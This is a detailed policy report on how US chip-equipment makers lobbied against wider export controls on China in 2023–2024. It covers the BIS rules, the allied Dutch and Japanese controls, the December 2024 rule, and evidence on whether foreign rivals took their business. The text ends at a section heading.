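# US chip-equipment makers' lobbying against wider export controls on China, 2023–2024

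## What do the US toolmakers sell, and what could they not sell to China by 2023?

Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are the three largest US makers of chipmaking tools, the machines that factories use to turn blank discs of silicon into computer chips. All three are based in California and sell to China. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted those sales, on the grounds that advanced chips help China's military and its work on artificial intelligence (AI). In 2023 and 2024 the three companies lobbied against further limits. Their main complaint was that the rules restricted them but not their foreign rivals, chiefly Tokyo Electron of Japan and ASML of the Netherlands. How far that was true in 2023 depends on which companies make which machines, and on technical differences between US, Dutch and Japanese law.

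### Who makes which machine

A fab, as the industry calls a chip factory, builds circuits on a silicon wafer layer by layer. Most layers go through the same cycle:

1. Deposition. A machine lays a very thin film of metal or insulating material over the wafer. Applied Materials leads here, and both Lam and Tokyo Electron compete with it.
2. Lithography. One machine coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical, and a second, the scanner, projects the circuit pattern onto it. Tokyo Electron leads in coating machines and ASML in scanners.
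3. Etching. Plasma or liquid chemicals eat away the film wherever the pattern leaves it exposed. Lam leads, with Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials behind it.
4. Inspection. Optical and electron-beam instruments measure the result and look for defects. KLA leads.

The fab repeats this many times before it has a finished wafer. The toolmakers also service the machines, which means installing, maintaining, repairing and tuning them and supplying spare parts. In Taiwan and South Korea, most suppliers keep their own staff inside the customer's fab, according to *A Seismic Shift*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Losing this servicing is a problem for a fab even if it already owns the machines.

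Tokyo Electron competes directly with Lam and Applied Materials in deposition and etching, so a Chinese fab that cannot get an etcher from Lam can often ask Tokyo Electron for a similar one. But before 2022 Lam had a global monopoly on certain etching machines for memory chips, according to a letter from Representative Zoe Lofgren and Senator Alex Padilla to the Commerce Department (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). KLA's products overlap much less with Tokyo Electron's.

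No US company sells lithography scanners for mass production. The main makers are ASML and two Japanese companies, Nikon and Canon, and only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners that print the finest patterns. ASML doesn't make etchers, so it couldn't supply a replacement if a US rule stopped Lam from selling one. It sells some measuring and inspection equipment that overlaps with KLA's, but Tokyo Electron is the rival that could take most of the lost orders.

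A country that cannot buy AI chips can try to make them, but it needs chipmaking equipment to do so. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* therefore argues that there is little point in blocking chip sales if China can still buy the equipment. China has no access to EUV scanners, so its leading chipmaker, SMIC, has used older deep ultraviolet scanners with a technique called multipatterning, which prints a single layer in several passes. The extra passes require more deposition and etching, so a fab without EUV relies more on the machines that Lam, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron sell.

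### The US rules of October 2022 and October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls. In 2022 it sent letters to KLA, Lam and Applied Materials forbidding them to supply Chinese fabs working below 14 nanometres without a licence, as Reuters reported in the Taipei Times. Such a letter binds only the company that receives it. BIS then issued general rules on 7 October 2022, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It revised them in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), which came out on 17 October 2023 and took effect a month later.

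Formally, these rules require the seller to get a licence rather than ban the sale. For China, BIS generally starts from a "presumption of denial", so the applicant has to produce enough evidence to change its mind. A chip counts as advanced if it is a logic chip at 16/14 nanometres or below (or with any non-planar transistor), DRAM (a computer's working memory) at 18 nanometres or below, or NAND (storage memory) with 128 layers or more.

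The broadest controls are country-wide, so a listed tool needs a licence whoever in China is buying it. The 2022 list covered deposition equipment. The 2023 revision added etchers, scanners, annealing and cleaning machines, and equipment for inspecting EUV masks. BIS chose tools that, with limited exceptions, are used only to make advanced logic chips. The United States had dropped its control on one kind of dry etcher in 2015 because countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that agrees common export lists, were selling the same thing. In 2023 it brought back a control on a narrower class of very precise etchers that only Wassenaar members could supply. One type on the new list has pulsed radio-frequency power, gas valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds and a wafer holder with at least twenty separately controlled temperature elements. The list also covers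 specially designed components, so an engineer needs a licence to bring one to China.

Most tools are not so specialised and work equally well for legacy chips, the older kinds that go into cars and appliances. For these tools BIS relies on an end-use control, which depends on what the customer makes. Any item under US jurisdiction, even a screw, needs a licence if the exporter knows that it will help to produce chips in a Chinese facility that makes advanced ones. "Facility" means the building, so a legacy production line in the same building counts too. The control covers spare parts for a service visit as well as the machine itself. If the exporter does not know what the facility makes, a chipmaking tool still needs a licence.

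That last provision requires the seller to investigate the customer's fab. A signed statement from the customer helps but is not conclusive, and a company that deliberately avoids finding out is breaking the rules. Exporters asked BIS to publish a list of the fabs covered, since two companies investigating the same fab could reach different conclusions. BIS sympathised and promised to add more names to its Entity List, but it left exporters responsible for investigating. A separate end-use control covers parts and technology that Chinese firms would use to build chipmaking tools of their own.

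The Entity List names foreign organisations, which by 2023 included Huawei and the memory maker YMTC. Suppliers generally need a licence to send them any goods, software or technology under US jurisdiction, whether or not the chips are advanced. Each entry sets its own policy for reviewing licence applications. The list does not restrict labour, but service engineers can do little without parts, software or technical data.

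The US-persons rule covers people and companies rather than products. In its October 2022 form, it required a licence before any US citizen, resident or company could ship, help to ship or service even wholly foreign equipment for an advanced fab in China. ASML reportedly told its US staff to stop serving Chinese customers while it worked out what this meant. The 2023 revision excluded individual Americans who work for companies with headquarters in the United States or a closely allied country. From 17 November 2023, an American engineer at Tokyo Electron could therefore service a Japanese machine in an advanced Chinese fab without a US licence. The exclusion did not extend to companies that are themselves US persons, so Lam was still bound by the rule.

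The rule also matters for US toolmakers' overseas factories. According to CSIS, the companies had greatly expanded production abroad to keep shipping to China within the letter of the law. A machine built in Malaysia with few US parts might fall outside the Entity List and the end-use control, but its American maker would still need a licence to sell it to an advanced fab. If the machine was an ordinary tool going to a listed fab that made only legacy chips, the maker might not need a licence.

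A machine that Tokyo Electron builds in Japan can come under US jurisdiction in two ways. In most cases, US rules apply once US parts make up more than 25 percent of the product's value. The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) also covers goods made abroad with certain US technology or software, or in a plant that depends on it. In either case, the foreign seller needs a US licence, as an American seller would. The new FDPRs of October 2022 covered advanced chips and supercomputers. BIS wrote none specifically for chipmaking tools until December 2024.

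In October 2023 the US government cut the US-content threshold to zero for only one class of machine, scanners that align one layer with the next to within 1.5 to 2.4 nanometres. The change applied only when the scanners were going to fabs that make advanced logic chips and the exporting country had no control of its own. It caught some older ASML scanners that the Dutch rules had left out. The US government thus extended its controls to a foreign machine with no American competitor, but not to Tokyo Electron's etchers, which compete directly with Lam's.

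### What the Netherlands and Japan did

Japan and the Netherlands both announced controls in March 2023. Japan required licences for 23 types of tool from July, and the Netherlands issued its list in June and enforced it from September. So for at least nine months after October 2022, the US toolmakers faced the new restrictions with no equivalent allied controls in force.

The lists did not close the gap either. In their August 2024 letter the House Science Committee Democrats and Padilla named four remaining mismatches:

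- End users and end uses. No ally has a list like the Entity List, and the United States restricts end uses that its allies do not.
- Licensing. US officials presume denial, and allied governments are much more lenient.
- The tool lists themselves, which do not fully match, though BIS was working on this with the allies.
- Memory. Only the United States controls memory chips and the tools for making them.

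The first of these is well supported. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, compared the legal systems one by one. Japan has an end-user list, but only for organisations involved in weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses, and the European Union has to rely on sanctions law. No ally had publicly put a Chinese chip company under end-user controls. Allen and Goldston also identify a gap that matters a great deal for servicing, though the letter does not list it separately. Dutch and Japanese restrictions on services apply only to weapons of mass destruction, and neither country puts advanced chipmaking in that category, whereas BIS does, by what Allen and Goldston call a novel judgment.

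The letter is right that Japan did not adopt a presumption of denial for licenses, but it leaves out an important exception in the US rules. Since November 2023, BIS has presumed approval under its end-use control when a foreign-made product outside US jurisdiction does the same job. This exception more or less follows the toolmakers' own argument.

When companies complained that the US was acting alone, BIS told them it expected Wassenaar to adopt the controls in due course. This was optimistic, because Wassenaar works by consensus, Russia is a member, and a new item can take up to three years to be adopted even when things go well. The Dutch and the Japanese had to use their own national powers. Allen and Goldston think the remaining differences between the countries' controls stem partly from political will or poor US diplomacy, as well as from missing legal authority.

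### One etcher, three customers

Suppose that three Chinese-owned fabs each want an ordinary plasma etcher, one that is on neither the US country-wide list nor Japan's list. Lam builds its version in the United States. Tokyo Electron builds an equivalent in Japan, with less than 25 percent US content and no US technology that would trigger the FDPR. The listed fab makes only legacy chips, which isolates the effect of the listing, and nobody involved has a military or weapons connection. In 2023 the position was this:

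| Customer | Lam: sale | Lam: service visit | Tokyo Electron: sale and service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed fab, legacy chips | Licence needed; the fab's own entry sets the review policy | Licence needed for parts, software and technical data, so in practice for the visit | No US or Japanese licence needed |
| Unlisted fab, legacy chips | No licence, provided Lam knows that the facility makes no advanced chips | No licence, on the same condition | No US or Japanese licence needed |
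| Unlisted fab, advanced chips | Licence needed; denial presumed, but approval presumed from 17 November if an equivalent foreign tool is available | Licence needed for parts, software and technical data, so in practice for the visit | No licence for the company; its American engineers needed a US one until 17 November |

As an exception to the last column, a US-made spare part that Tokyo Electron ships separately is still a US item, so it would need a US licence to go to the listed fab or the advanced fab.

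If the machine was instead one of the high-precision etchers that BIS added to the country-wide list, Lam needed a licence from 17 November 2023 to sell it to any of the three customers, including the unlisted legacy fab. BIS would decide applications for the legacy fab case by case. Tokyo Electron needed a Japanese licence if its machine fell within Japan's 23 types, whether or not the buyer was on a US list.

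The advanced-fab row matters most for the ordinary etcher. In principle, Lam could point to Tokyo Electron's machine after 17 November and expect approval. But BIS gave no test for what counts as performing the same function, and Lam would still have to wait for an answer while its rival could ship. BIS has up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, according to *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. When a supplier of goods not on the US control list raised the same worry about delay, BIS conceded that exports without a licence move faster. It advised applying before the customer places an order, since a licence generally lasts four years.

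## What did the companies ask for in 2023 and 2024, and what did they get?

Even before the 2023 rules, the industry complained that foreign rivals could ship while US firms waited for a licence. In January 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association objected to "unilateral (i.e., U.S.-only) controls" in its *SIA Comments to BIS on October 2022 IFR* (2023). The toolmakers made the same case in Washington for the next two years. They got some of what they wanted when the rule that BIS issued on 2 December 2024 left out several of their Chinese customers. But the rule also tightened the limits on US firms and exempted Tokyo Electron and ASML from its new controls on foreign-made machines. Officials disagree about how much the lobbying achieved, and most of them spoke anonymously.

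### Before and after the October 2023 rule

Chipmakers, rather than toolmakers, made the most prominent lobbying trip of 2023. In July, with BIS about to revise its controls, the heads of Intel, Qualcomm and Nvidia were preparing for talks in Washington, according to Leonard and King (2023), in *Chipmaker CEOs head to Washington to fight restrictions on selling to China*. Their companies opposed new limits on chipmaking tools as well as on chips. They didn't expect to stop all the new controls, but they hoped to persuade the White House that an escalation would spoil its attempt to repair relations with Beijing. Mike Gallagher, the Republican chair of the House committee on competition with China, said it was alarming that US chief executives still wanted weaker controls.

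By then, the toolmakers had lost more than the chip companies. Leonard and King report that firms such as Applied Materials had taken the biggest hits to revenue and had cut billions of dollars from their forecasts. But in public, mostly trade bodies argued their case. SEMI, which represents companies across the chip supply chain, responded to the October rule with a short statement about "the risks of unilateral and broad controls" and promised to keep telling the administration about the effects. SEMI calls itself "country neutral" and has members around the world, which may explain the mild tone. It can more easily oppose US-only rules than ask for curbs on a Japanese or Dutch company.

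The Semiconductor Industry Association speaks for the US industry and was much blunter. In its *SIA Comments to BIS on Semiconductor Manufacturing IFR* (2024), filed that January, it accepted that Washington, Tokyo and The Hague had agreed on a list of machines. Its objection was to the end-use control and the US-persons rule, which no ally had copied. It asked BIS to get the allies to adopt:

- the same list of controlled items
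- the same exceptions
- the same policy on granting licences
- the same controls on end users and end uses
- a "no undercut" rule, so that one government would not license a sale that another had refused.

The association also considered BIS's presumption of approval for tools with a foreign equivalent inadequate, because some companies had waited years for licences and the industry would have to prepare thousands of applications. The association wanted BIS to fast-track a company's application once a competitor had a licence for a comparable product.

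It also called the end-use controls "arguably unnecessary" now that BIS had listed the most advanced tools. If BIS had agreed, Lam could have resumed selling ordinary etchers to advanced Chinese fabs that were not on the Entity List. So part of the industry wanted existing rules loosened as well as a halt to new ones.

Applied Materials (2026) reports spending $1.91 million on federal lobbying in 2022, $1.99 million in 2023 and $2.41 million in 2024. The 21 percent rise in 2024 is consistent with accounts of a heavier campaign that year, but the totals cover every subject the company lobbied on. Its *Lobbying Report* (2024) for the first quarter lists "export control policy" as one item in one of five subject areas, alongside tax, immigration and the defence budget. The same entry lists the Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments and the National Security Council among the bodies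 contacted. Franklin Square Group, an outside lobbying firm, earned $50,000 from KLA in the last quarter of 2023. The firm's filings, collected by ProPublica, list proposed changes to export controls on chipmaking equipment among the subjects it lobbied on.

### The $6 billion argument

By March 2024 the US government was considering blacklisting six Chinese chipmakers, including ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's leading DRAM maker, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Asia Times. Officials linked several of the six to Huawei, which leads China's effort to design its own AI chips.

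That spring the toolmakers met officials to discuss three of these Huawei-linked companies. According to two government officials cited in Swanson's December 2024 New York Times story, *How U.S. Firms Battled a Government Crackdown to Keep Tech Sales*, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam said they had already earned $6 billion from the three companies and planned to sell them billions of dollars' worth more. The toolmakers saw the $6 billion as a measure of what a ban would cost them, but the officials at the meeting were stunned by how much US equipment had already gone to Huawei's partners.

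This is the officials' version of a private meeting, but it fits a wider pattern. More than a dozen current and former officials described the industry's efforts to limit the rules, according to *How US tech firms fought govt rules to keep selling to China* (2024), a reprint in The Straits Times.

By July the companies were telling officials that existing policy had cost them billions in revenue and was driving customers to foreign suppliers. Heidi Luo, summarising Bloomberg's reporting for BTW Media, says the US industry proposed an alternative based on the Unverified List. BIS uses this list for foreign buyers whose use of US goods it has been unable to check, and a listing normally means extra paperwork rather than a ban. The proposal would require a licence for some high-risk transactions with these buyers. Tom's Hardware, in *U.S. planning 'draconian' sanctions against China's semiconductor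 industry*, summarises the same Bloomberg report but presents the idea as one of the government's own options. Both may be right if officials had taken up the industry's suggestion. The proposal would presumably have hurt the toolmakers less than losing customers entirely to the Entity List.

### The threat to ASML and Tokyo Electron

The government responded to the complaint about foreign rivals by seeking to restrict the rivals too. Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, went to Japan and the Netherlands in June 2024 to ask for tighter limits. In July Bloomberg reported that Washington had told both governments that, if they refused, it could apply the FDPR to ASML and Tokyo Electron, which would require US licences for the companies' sales to China. One aim was to stop the two companies servicing restricted machines that Chinese fabs already owned.

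The US toolmakers wanted limits on their competitors, but they didn't want Washington to impose them through the FDPR. According to Luo, they feared that Japan and the Netherlands would become defiant and stop cooperating. The Semiconductor Industry Association had also raised a commercial concern, telling BIS in January that foreign customers were already avoiding US parts to stay clear of US rules, and that the FDPR made this worse. The toolmakers preferred that Japan and the Netherlands write equivalent rules themselves, which neither government was keen to do.

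The threat lasted about two weeks in public. On 31 July Reuters reported a draft rule that would extend the FDPR to tools from Israel, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia but exempt Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and about 30 other countries. Tokyo Electron's shares closed up 7.4 percent. RTÉ carried the story as *New US rule on foreign chip equipment exports to China*, which quotes an official saying that controls need "multilateral buy-in" to work. The draft was due out in August, along with new Entity List entries and limits on memory chips. Bloomberg's *U.S. weighs new restrictions on China's access to AI memory chips* (2024) reported that, because of the exemptions, the new equipment limits would mainly affect US companies.

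Some of the threat remained. A person directly involved told Bloomberg that Washington would still hold the power and that the allies' companies would behave accordingly (AJOT, *ASML, Tokyo Electron shielded from US chip export rules for now*). Investment analyst Amir Anvarzadeh thought the exemption made sense only if the allies were about to tighten their own rules. In late November, though, *U.S. preps China chip curbs that stop short of early proposals* (Hawkins, 2024) reported that the allies had shown little interest in aligning with an administration that had two months left.

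### The Lofgren–Padilla letter

On 13 August, two weeks after news of the exemption, Lofgren and Padilla, both Democrats from the toolmakers' home state of California, wrote to Estevez. They asked BIS to pause any further US-only controls until it had shown that these would not damage American competitiveness. They warned that another round could send long-standing companies into a "death spiral", in which lower revenue would reduce research and lead to further lost sales. They called on BIS to use every form of leverage to get the allies to match US controls, and offered to support tariffs on allied technology that competed with US firms in the American market.

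In their letter, Lofgren and Padilla made the toolmakers' case in terms that a supporter of export controls could accept. They backed targeted controls and presented the problem as unfairness between allies. They also cited market-share losses to Tokyo Electron and ASML, but these claims need checking against sales data.

They wrote that neither they nor the companies they had spoken to were "asking to reenter the Chinese market", but the companies had never left it. China supplied 40 percent of Lam's revenue in the last quarter of 2023 and 31 percent a year later, according to Fortune (2025). The world's five largest toolmakers, including ASML and Tokyo Electron, sold $38 billion of equipment to China in 2024. That was 66 percent more than in 2022 and about 39 percent of their total revenue, according to a House investigation summarised in TrendForce's *U.S. Lawmakers Say China Bought Nearly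 $40B in Chipmaking Gear* (2025).

The assurance makes sense if it refers only to the advanced fabs that the toolmakers had already lost as customers. Even then, it is hard to reconcile with the trade association's suggestion seven months earlier that BIS could do without the end-use controls that kept the toolmakers out of those fabs. The companies' immediate aim was to keep customers that BIS might soon stop them from supplying.

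BIS did not grant the pause, though the rule came out about three months later than planned. In November the House Select Committee on the CCP pushed in the opposite direction from the companies. Its *Letter to KLA* (2024) objected to the scale of US, Japanese and Dutch tool sales to China.

### The rule of 2 December 2024

The package had four main parts:

- BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List. More than 100 of them were Chinese toolmakers, including Naura, one of the largest. The list also included several chipmakers linked to Huawei.
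- Another two dozen types of chipmaking tool and three kinds of software came under control.
- High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that AI processors need, now required a licence for China from its second generation onwards. The 2022 and 2023 rules had set no country-wide limit on it, as CSIS points out.
- Two new FDPRs extended US control over machines made abroad. One covered advanced tools going to China. The other covered a much wider range of tools and parts, but only for sixteen organisations close to Huawei and SMIC.

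A foreign-made tool could fall under the new FDPRs if it contained a single chip made with US technology. The rules exempted tools from Japan and the Netherlands but not those from South Korea, which the July draft had also exempted. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*, a research note on the rules, describes the exemptions as conditional, since Washington expected the exempt governments to adopt comparable controls and could withdraw the exemptions if they didn't.

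The US toolmakers got nearly the opposite of what they had asked for. According to *U.S. tightens curbs on China's access to AI memory, chip tools* (Hawkins, 2024), one purpose of the new FDPRs was to stop the companies from avoiding the controls through their overseas factories. Lam therefore lost some of the freedom it had gained by building abroad, while Tokyo Electron continued to ship from Japan under Japanese rules.

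The gap in servicing also remained. Japan and the Netherlands agreed to stop sending specialised parts containing US technology to Chinese companies making advanced chips, officials told the Washington Post, whose report Stars and Stripes reprinted. The two countries did not agree to copy the US ban on service work itself, which would have required new legislation in both.

BIS made some concessions to the industry. Rhodium Group see the longer Entity List partly as a response to exporters' requests for a list of restricted fabs. A new licence exception allowed some sales of equipment for legacy chips. In return, companies had to report within one business day of learning that a fab was using such a tool for advanced chips.

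BIS's most valuable concession may have been to leave some Chinese companies and fabs off the list. It left out CXMT, although the company was trying to develop HBM and some officials had pushed to include it. It also left out Shenzhen Pengjin High-Tech, a Chinese toolmaker that the administration had considered listing, and several fabs that SMIC had built since its own listing in 2020. Those fabs could still buy any US technology that no other rule covered. Shares in Lam, Applied Materials and KLA rose that day, evidently because investors had feared tighter controls.

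### Did the lobbying shape the rule?

A few days before publication, Hawkins called the near-final draft "a partial win" for the three US toolmakers. They had argued for months against US-only limits on important Chinese customers, including six Huawei suppliers, and the draft listed only some of the six.

Two US officials told The Washington Post that the toolmakers had run a well-funded campaign to relax the new controls on Huawei's fabs and had found Commerce receptive. They said the White House and the State, Energy and Defense departments then blocked the change. But a third official told the paper that industry lobbying "was not part of the interagency calculus". Swanson reports that the government rejected the toolmakers' plea over the three Huawei-linked companies, which is closer to the first two officials' account.

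Much of this can be reconciled because the reports deal with different customers. The Post's first two officials and Swanson both describe failed attempts to protect companies close to Huawei. Hawkins's "partial win" refers mainly to companies that were never added to the list, especially CXMT. The third official may also be right in a narrow sense, since lobbying could have influenced what Commerce proposed without anyone raising it when the departments met. But all three of the Post's sources were anonymous participants in a dispute between departments, and each may have had reasons to present it in a particular way.

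Even the defeat over the Huawei-linked companies may have been only partial. The December list included three chipmakers with Huawei ties, Qingdao Si'En, SwaySure and Shenzhen Pensun Technology, which are probably the three from the spring meeting. Bloomberg reported that BIS set a presumption of denial for Qingdao Si'En but promised the other two case-by-case review of technology that broader US controls did not already cover. The Post reported a presumption of denial for SwaySure without drawing that distinction. If Bloomberg is right, the toolmakers failed to prevent the listings but could still hope to sell some ordinary equipment to two of the three companies.

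Allied governments' objections explain other parts of the rule better than the companies' lobbying does. Japan and the Netherlands had resisted the FDPR, and the exemption benefited Tokyo Electron and ASML at the expense of their US competitors. The US toolmakers had opposed using the FDPR against allies only because they hoped the allies would adopt matching rules themselves, and those rules were not in place when BIS published the rule.

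The role of lobbying is hardest to determine for CXMT, which was left off the Entity List. Officials and analysts quoted by the Post attributed the omission of fabs from the list to pressure from both allies and American industry. Allies and industry had similar interests in this case because CXMT was a major customer of toolmakers outside China. Rhodium Group also makes this point, but suggests that BIS may have thought a listing unnecessary because the new rule controlled the etchers that cut very deep, narrow holes, which CXMT would need to make HBM. The omission was in the toolmakers' interest, but that alone does not show that their lobbying caused it.

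### Criticism and defence

Gregory Allen, an export-control specialist at CSIS, told the Post that the controls were weaker than they should have been. He could see an argument for selling China almost everything and another for selling it very little. But he thought the worst choice was to announce a cut-off and then leave so many loopholes that the United States suffered most of the downsides for a fraction of the benefit. He found it especially odd to stretch the FDPR so far and then exempt many of the fabs it might have reached. Other analysts and officials blamed the months of negotiation, which gave Chinese firms time to stockpile the tools the rule would cover and gave the toolmakers more time to sell them.

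Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called the package "groundbreaking and sweeping" and the strongest the United States had yet enacted against China's chipmaking. She acknowledged that the government wanted American companies to succeed, but defended the compromises mainly by arguing that controls work only if allies take part. Rhodium Group also thought early press reports had undersold the rule. It judged that the listings and foreign direct product rules together could do serious damage, provided Japan and the Netherlands followed with their own controls.

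The leaders of the House China committee disagreed about the rule. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, was satisfied. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman, welcomed the limits on HBM but wrote to Raimondo two days after the rule was published to ask why Commerce had spared CXMT. He also objected that the rule in effect blocked all shipments to SMIC's Beijing site while allowing case-by-case sales of some items to SMIC in Shanghai. He saw "no national security justification" for such loopholes, and asked Commerce to preserve all its documents and communications about the rule so that the incoming Trump administration could look for more of them.

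## Did US-only controls hand business to foreign rivals?

The toolmakers' central claim is a chain of five steps:

1. A US rule stops an American company from selling a machine in China.
2. A foreign rival sells a similar machine instead, which the industry calls backfill.
3. The American company's revenue falls.
4. The company spends less on research.
5. Its technical lead shrinks, and it loses customers outside China too.

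Foreign toolmakers took market share in China from American companies after October 2022. But revenue at Applied Materials, Lam and KLA stayed close to record levels, and none of the main studies shows that the controls made these companies cut research.

### Two examples from the August 2024 letter

Lofgren and Padilla cited two cases to support their request for a pause. In one, Lam had to abandon its machines at YMTC, the Chinese memory maker, in late 2022. According to the House Science Committee Democrats, Tokyo Electron, which was also working in the fab, very quickly developed similar technology and took Lam's place.

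The claim that US-only controls hand business to foreign rivals is plausible, and even critics of the toolmakers accept much of it. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) call the industry's warnings overblown in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis. But they agree that only Lam and Tokyo Electron can make the cryogenic etchers that advanced NAND memory needs. With no Chinese alternative, a US ban on Lam would give Tokyo Electron the market, though they think Tokyo Electron might win the business anyway with a better machine.

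Lam lost business, but only briefly. Its finance chief, Douglas Bettinger, told investors that a Chinese NAND customer, perhaps Lam's largest, had been strong in 2022 and "went away in '23". Other Chinese customers made up the difference, and Patel and colleagues estimate that Lam recovered within a year.

The KLA example is much weaker. The letter, citing KLA, says that Tokyo Electron seized the world market for an EUV inspection technology that KLA once dominated. This description best fits a different Japanese firm, Lasertec, which had a near-monopoly in inspection for EUV production (Fortune, 2024). Lasertec's machines check the masks that carry the circuit pattern, using the same EUV light as the scanner.

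KLA had led mask inspection for four decades. The industry analyst Hutcheson wrote in *The Chip Insider* that KLA consciously decided not to build such a system, although chipmakers wanted one. Lasertec (2025) dates the launch of its own to 2019, three years before the October 2022 rules. Chinese fabs would also have had little use for the machine, because they have no EUV scanners. Unless Lofgren and Padilla had some other technology in mind, KLA lost this market because of a product decision, not export controls.

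The letter also cites ASML, whose revenue rose 35 percent between 2022 and 2023 as its revenue in China rose 161 percent. But no American company sells a competing scanner, so most of that money could not have gone to Lam, Applied Materials or KLA.

### What a blacklisted customer costs its American suppliers

The main academic support for the claim comes from economists at the New York Fed, the Federal Reserve Board and the University of Massachusetts. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens to American companies when BIS puts one of their Chinese customers on the Entity List or a similar list. The *Journal of Financial Economics* published the study in 2026.

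The economists collected the listings by hand and matched them to a database of which companies supply which. They then compared each affected supplier with American firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customer. The comparison runs from three years before a listing to three years after it. They found that:

- Affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent relative to the comparison firms, and their employment by 6.6 percent.
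- Their shares lost 2.5 percent in the twenty days after a listing, beyond what market movements would explain. That is $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion for all 156 of them.
- They also dropped Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, and formed 60 to 68 percent fewer new relationships with Chinese buyers. They did not find replacements at home or in allied countries.
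- The listed Chinese firms took on more Chinese suppliers. Non-US companies that already supplied them saw their revenue rise, and the effect was stronger for companies in countries allied to the United States.

This supports the causal chain as far as the fall in revenue. The economists did not measure research spending. Capital investment, the closest thing they did measure, showed no significant change. They take this to mean that listings force short-term adjustments, such as job cuts, without much changing a company's long-term opportunities.

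It is also unclear how well the averages describe three toolmakers, since most of the listed customers were in telecoms, transport and electronics. The share-price data cover 2010 to 2022, so they include very little time after the October 2022 rules, and the study covers blacklisting rather than country-wide or end-use controls. CSIS's *Collateral Damage*, a 2024 memo that Lofgren and Padilla cite, wrongly attributes the $130 billion loss to the October 2022 announcement. The figure is the total for the affected suppliers across twelve years of listings.

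The letter warns of a "death spiral," which the same memo describes only as a worst case. The memo also reports that US exports of chipmaking tools to China fell by only about 8 percent, from $6.4 billion in 2022 to $5.9 billion in 2023.

Some supporters of controls accept that American firms lost profits. In CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a debate with Marco Macchiavelli, one of the study's authors, the other side concedes the losses but argues that American firms' position relative to their competitors matters more. On this view, the main danger is that foreign companies will undercut the controls and help China catch up. This is very close to the toolmakers' own complaint, but here it is an argument for wider controls rather than fewer.

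### What the toolmakers told researchers

*The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, by Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich, makes the fullest case for the companies. CSIS published it in November 2024 with funding from Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, a smaller American maker of inspection equipment.

Several US toolmakers told the researchers that they had rapidly lost share in Chinese fabs to suppliers from third countries. They said the damage extends well beyond the machines that BIS controls. Chinese fabs may avoid American suppliers even for ordinary tools, because Washington could later cut off parts and servicing. Some foreign suppliers exploit this fear by advertising that their machines contain no US parts. American companies may also turn down legal sales for fear of breaking complicated rules.

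Reinsch and colleagues also cite public data showing that in early 2024 Japan was selling China $3.32 billion of chipmaking tools and similar equipment a quarter, 82 percent more than a year before. Chinese toolmakers were growing fast too, with 2023 revenue up by about half at Naura and by 32 percent at its rival AMEC.

None of this shows how many sales moved from American companies to foreign ones, and the researchers admit that public data on market share are too limited to tell. Their evidence for lost share comes largely from interviews with companies that wanted looser controls, in a report that one of those companies helped pay for. The companies may well have been telling the truth, but readers can't verify their claims from the report.

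Even the size of the Chinese competition is uncertain. Two CSIS reports differ by a factor of four on Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market in 2023. Reinsch and colleagues say it nearly doubled to 40 percent that year, while Gregory Allen's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* puts it at 9.6 percent and mentions an outside estimate of 15 percent.

### Record revenue

Allen's report, which the RAND Corporation funded, uses the companies' published accounts. The combined revenue of Applied Materials, Lam and KLA grew faster in China than in the rest of the world in every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figures are estimates. The same was true of ASML and of the two largest Japanese companies, Tokyo Electron and Advantest.

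Patel and colleagues also looked at profits and research. In the two years after October 2022, which included an industry downturn, the big toolmakers' revenue stayed near its all-time high. Their gross margins widened, mainly because of China, and their research spending showed no sign of the squeeze that Lofgren and Padilla described. This is the most direct evidence on the research step of the companies' argument, and it counts against them. It can't rule out that the companies would have spent even more on research without the controls.

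Executives also sounded much calmer when they spoke to investors:

- Gary Dickerson, the chief executive of Applied Materials, estimated that trade rules had closed more than 10 percent of the Chinese market to the company. It had still grown faster than the wider equipment market in 2023, for the fifth year in a row.
- Applied's finance chief, Brice Hill, expected no material further impact from the October 2023 rules.
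- Rick Wallace, who runs KLA, said in 2023 that its market share in China "continues to be strong".

These remarks are hard to reconcile with what toolmakers told CSIS about rapidly losing share. Executives have obvious reasons both to reassure shareholders and to alarm Washington. Some people in the industry told Reinsch and colleagues that companies avoid discussing lost Chinese business for fear of how investors will react. But securities law punishes companies for misleading investors, so the reassuring remarks probably deserve more weight.

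Hill also argued that if the United States stopped a machine from going to China, it would go somewhere else. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told analysts much the same in July 2024, saying that ASML forecasts its sales from world demand for wafers, regardless of which country makes them.

The companies' reassurance to investors that sales lost in China would be made up elsewhere holds best for machines that foreign rivals would find hardest to replace. If the controls prevent a Chinese fab from making its chips, a fab in Taiwan or Arizona has to make them, and it needs machines. But if Tokyo Electron equips the Chinese fab instead of Lam, the chips still come from China, no other fab needs an extra etcher, and Lam loses the sale.

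Patel and colleagues make a similar distinction. For machines that are easier to make, such as etchers for some mature processes, they expect subsidised Chinese firms like AMEC to take the business whatever the US government does. For machines that are harder to make, they accept that a US-only ban is "lose-lose", because the American company loses the business and China gets the technology anyway. They want the United States and its allies to restrict those machines together.

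### Who supplied the extra machines?

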